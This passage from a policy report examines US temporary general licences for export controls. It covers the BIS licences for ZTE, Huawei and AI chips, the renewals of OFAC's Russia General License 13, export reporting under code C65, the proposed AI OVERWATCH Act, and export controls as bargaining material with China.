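All six TGLs described so far have ended, and none lasted much more than two years, so in practice they were temporary. The checks on them were weak. Companies kept records and, from 2023, put a special code on some export declarations, but the government does not appear to have published how much trade any of them permitted.

### What became of each licence

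High-bandwidth memory has its own row in the table because BIS set a separate end date for it.

| TGL | First end date | Extensions | Actual end | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2016 | 30 June 2016 | 4 | 29 March 2017 | Overtaken: BIS took ZTE off the Entity List |
| Huawei, 2019 | 19 August 2019 | 5 | 13 August 2020 | Lapsed, but a standing permission replaced the part on security research |
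| AI chips, 2022 | 7 April 2023 | 0 | 7 April 2023 | Lapsed; BIS issued a similar TGL seven months later |
| Tool parts, 2023 | 31 December 2025 | 1, which never took effect | 31 December 2025 | Overtaken: an old instruction deleted it, apparently by accident |
| AI chips, 2023 | 31 December 2025 | 0 | 31 December 2025 | Lapsed for plants in China; a standing licence exception covers many plants elsewhere |
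| High-bandwidth memory, 2024 | 31 December 2026 | 0 | 31 December 2025 | Overtaken by the same deletion |
| Affiliates of listed companies, 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 0 | 10 November 2025 | Overtaken: BIS suspended the whole rule |

Nine of the ten extensions were for ZTE and Huawei, whose licences initially ran for about three months. The two TGLs of 2023 lasted longest, at just over 25 months, because BIS set a distant end date when it issued them. The number of renewals is therefore a poor guide to how long a licence lasts.

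Relief can also continue when BIS issues a new licence. BIS never extended either TGL for AI chips, but together the two let companies test such chips in China for about 31 of the 39 months from October 2022 to December 2025.

Companies usually learned of an extension late. BIS published the ZTE renewals two to eleven days before the licence would have expired. Four of the five Huawei renewals took effect in time, but the Federal Register printed them after the previous end date had passed. Toolmakers got much more warning. *Revision BIS License Type C65* shows that BIS had moved the end date for tool parts to December 2026 by early December 2024, almost 13 months before the original end date.

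### General License 13

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, has renewed one of its own general licences far more often than BIS has renewed any TGL. Treasury's Directive 4 prohibits certain transactions with Russia's central bank, finance ministry and National Wealth Fund. American companies that still operate in Russia have to pay taxes and buy permits there, which can involve those bodies. The renewed licence, OFAC's *General License No. 13R*, allows such payments by these companies and by companies they own or control. The transactions must be necessary for day-to-day operations in Russia, according to Global Sanctions' *US renews Russia GL authorising some transactions with the Russian Central Bank* (2026).

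Each version has an end date, and OFAC replaces it with a new version under the next letter:

| Version | Issued | End date |
|---|---|---|
| 13O | 29 September 2025 | 9 January 2026 |
| 13P | 6 January 2026 | 9 April 2026 |
| 13Q | 8 April 2026 | Replaced by 13R in July |
| 13R | 8 July 2026 | 9 October 2026 |

If OFAC skipped no letters, 13R was the eighteenth renewal. Companies have also had less and less warning. OFAC issued 13O ten days before the previous version expired, 13P three days before, and 13Q one day before. The figure for 13P is based on Baker McKenzie (2026), which gives the previous version's end date as 9 January.

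OFAC posts each version on its website immediately, and companies can use it as soon as it appears. The Federal Register is much slower. It carried OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Web General License 13O* (2026) on 20 January, eleven days after that version expired.

OFAC did not have to give General License 13 a quarterly deadline. Its list of current licences from spring 2026 includes General License 14, which covers clearing and settlement under the same directive, in its original version of 2 March 2022. The most likely reason for the difference is that the government does not want companies to count on staying in Russia. But companies owe Russian taxes for as long as they operate there, so if OFAC let the licence lapse, they would have to break US law, break Russian law or leave. Because this is well known, the quarterly deadline puts little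 pressure on anyone.

OFAC also uses renewals to delay a permission. Venezuela General License 5V, issued in March 2026, allows transactions connected with a bond of the state oil company only from 5 May 2026. OFAC has repeatedly reissued the licence to postpone the start date.

ECRA does not limit how often BIS may extend a TGL, so BIS could keep extending one, as OFAC has done. It has had less reason to, because a chip designer can move its testing out of China, but a company that owes Russian taxes has to pay them in Russia. BIS set no end date for quantum computing, where the need had no foreseeable end.

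### Are short terms a good idea?

Supporters of short licence terms argue that the threat of expiry keeps pressure on the target company. ZTE is the best example because it replaced senior executives before the first renewal, although it also deceived the government while the licence was in force. The argument does not apply to Huawei, which could do nothing to earn an extension.

Short terms are also supposed to let officials correct mistakes. BIS tightened the Huawei licence when it renewed it in August 2019, but the renewal also removed the permission for 5G standards work, and BIS later had to soften that change with a separate rule. BIS can also correct a licence without waiting for it to expire. It amended General Order No. 4 twice in the winter of 2024–25, long before either TGL in it was due to end.

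An end date forces officials to decide whether relief should continue, but the apparent accident with the parts TGL suggests that a decision to extend can still fail to take effect.

Critics say repeated short extensions reward lobbying. Companies have to make their case again every few months, which is easier for a large company with a Washington office than for a small supplier. But BIS has refused industry requests, most clearly when it ended the Huawei licence.

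The claim that short terms deter investment is plausible but hard to test. No company seems to have said publicly, in a financial filing or testimony to Congress, how much investment it held back because of a TGL's end date.

The evidence is somewhat better on whether renewals lead companies to expect more renewals. A company that assumed BIS would always extend the Huawei licence would have been right five times, then wrong in August 2020. The same assumption about General License 13 would have been right every time up to July 2026.

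### What the government can count

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to ask for comments before it issues or extends a temporary general licence. The Huawei licence is the only one in the table on which it held a separate consultation, which came with the fourth extension, ten months after the licence began. For the much larger remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS set a 60-day comment period, which runs from publication to 18 January 2027.

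Export declarations go to the government automatically, unlike the records that companies keep. A company exporting goods from the United States under either of the 2023 TGLs had to enter the licence code C65 and the item's ECCN in the Automated Export System.

In December 2024 the government told companies which ECCNs they could report with code C65, and until what date. The system would reject a declaration with any other combination as a "fatal error". This automatic check could stop Calder Devices from using the TGL for a product that was not on the list, but it could not detect that a Chinese company had bought the plant in Suzhou or that the finished boards were going to Shanghai.

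Both TGLs used the same code, C65, so an analyst would have to tell them apart by ECCN. A declaration with 3A090.b would be for AI chips, while one with 3B992 would be for tool parts.

The figures for tool parts probably have a gap. The December 2024 list left out 3B991, which the parts TGL covered, and included 3A991, a code for certain electronic components. The Census Bureau's *Update to Automated Export System (AES) Appendix F* later removed 3A991 and added 3B991. Brandsma's American valves are classified under 3B991. If the system followed the earlier list, their supplier could not have declared them under C65 until the correction, and would have had to delay the shipment or report it under another code.

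Neither BIS nor the Census Bureau appears to have published a total for C65, and any total would cover only exports from the United States.

Congress has obtained much more detail about individual licences. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used his powers under ECRA to release information from applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, almost four times as many as BIS approved. Some of the approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the US defence department has designated as Chinese military companies. A committee investigating a TGL would have no applications to release, so it would have to start with export declarations and then ask companies for their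 records.

### What Congress has proposed

Mast had already proposed to ban general licences for AI chips going to China. In December 2025 he and six colleagues introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which would write a licence requirement for data-centre AI chips into ECRA. The requirement would apply to any recipient located or headquartered in a "country of concern", or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. These countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while Nicolás Maduro was in power, Venezuela.

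BIS would have to send each application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. In that time Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution, though the president could veto the resolution, as with a disapproval resolution under the CRA. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this process to the way Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976.

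Under the same bill, BIS "may not issue a general license" to fulfil the new requirement. Without that clause, BIS could avoid the congressional review entirely, since a general licence involves no application to send to the committees.

The ban would also affect companies with no Chinese owners or customers. Calder's German-owned plant is in Suzhou, China, so BIS could not issue another TGL like the one Calder used, even though the chips were going to Munich. Calder would need an individual licence. Before approving it, BIS would have to certify to Congress, among other things, that the export would not reduce the supply of such chips to American users.

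Under the bill, BIS could still issue a new TGL for chipmaking parts, because the bill does not cover them. It could also issue one for testing chips at a German-owned plant in Vietnam, because Vietnam is not a country of concern. BIS could also bring back General Order No. 7, but the order would not satisfy the new requirement for AI chips.

The bill does not define "general license" or mention licence exceptions. BIS might try to call the same relief an exception, but it would struggle to defend one that let companies ship without a licence the statute requires. It also could not suspend the requirement with a stay, because an agency can suspend its own rules but not an act of Congress. Officials could still decline to enforce the law, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule before GAO objected.

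#### The version for the defence bill

In June 2026 Mast offered a revised text as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) in the House of Representatives, to become part of the annual defence bill. It kept the ban on general licences and made several other changes:

- BIS would have to refuse every licence for the most powerful chips, including any with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more. A lower threshold would apply to chips first marketed after 1 January 2026.
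- Congress would get 60 days instead of 30 to review applications that BIS submitted between 10 July and 7 September, a period that includes its summer recess.
- The resolution blocking a sale could contain only the type and quantity of the chips and the name of the buyer.

Nvidia's H200 appears to fall outside the flat refusal, so BIS could still license it to individual Chinese customers. But both versions would cancel existing licences for countries of concern and make BIS refuse all new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on AI competition. Until then, Calder could not get even an individual licence for Suzhou.

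Both versions would also let "trusted" American companies send chips to other countries without individual licences if they kept ownership and control of the chips. The bill's sponsors therefore accept some exports without an application for each shipment, provided the government has vetted the company first, whereas a TGL requires no such vetting.

Senators have introduced a bill under the same title. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three measures on exports to China to the defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The last two are less about the kind of licence a company uses. The MATCH Act deals with which chipmaking equipment countries control, and the Chip Security Act deals mainly with tracking where exported chips end up.

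None of the three was law on 8 December, when a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. The bill would further restrict China's access to AI chips, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). BIS will lose the power to issue TGLs for chips going to China only if the version that becomes law includes the clause from the June amendment.

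### Controls as bargaining material

Members of Congress also disagree with the administration about whether it should negotiate over export controls at all. When President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about the meeting. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Democrats as pressuring the president over his dealings with Xi.

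The case for bargaining is that the United States can get something valuable in return. As part of the truce with China, Washington suspended the affiliates rule and Beijing suspended some of its own controls. One of those, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), covers gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite and superhard materials. American manufacturers need these materials. If a US control adds only a little security, suspending it for a while to get them could be a good deal.

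A temporary suspension makes such a deal easier because neither government has to give up its controls permanently. Each can restore them if the other stops cooperating.

The case against suspending the affiliates rule in exchange for gallium exports is that those exports do nothing to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, which was the reason BIS gave for the rule. China also secured the suspension about a month after announcing its own controls, so it has good reason to retaliate again. The United States asks allied governments to copy its controls at a cost to their own companies, and they may be less willing if they think Washington might trade its own controls away.

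The harm a suspension does depends on the goods. If a subsidiary of a listed company buys an advanced machine during a two-month suspension, BIS can restore the restriction afterwards but cannot easily get the machine back. The argument for bargaining is therefore stronger for controls on goods that a buyer has to keep replacing, such as chemicals or spare parts, than for controls on equipment that lasts for years.

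TGLs have played only a small part in this bargaining. ZTE received its licence in return for commitments from the company, not the Chinese government, and in the truce the United States offered a stay rather than a TGL.

Both governments have to decide again in January 2027. China's suspension of its restrictions on gallium and the other materials ends 17 days after the US stay, so Beijing will know whether the affiliates rule has returned before it has to decide.
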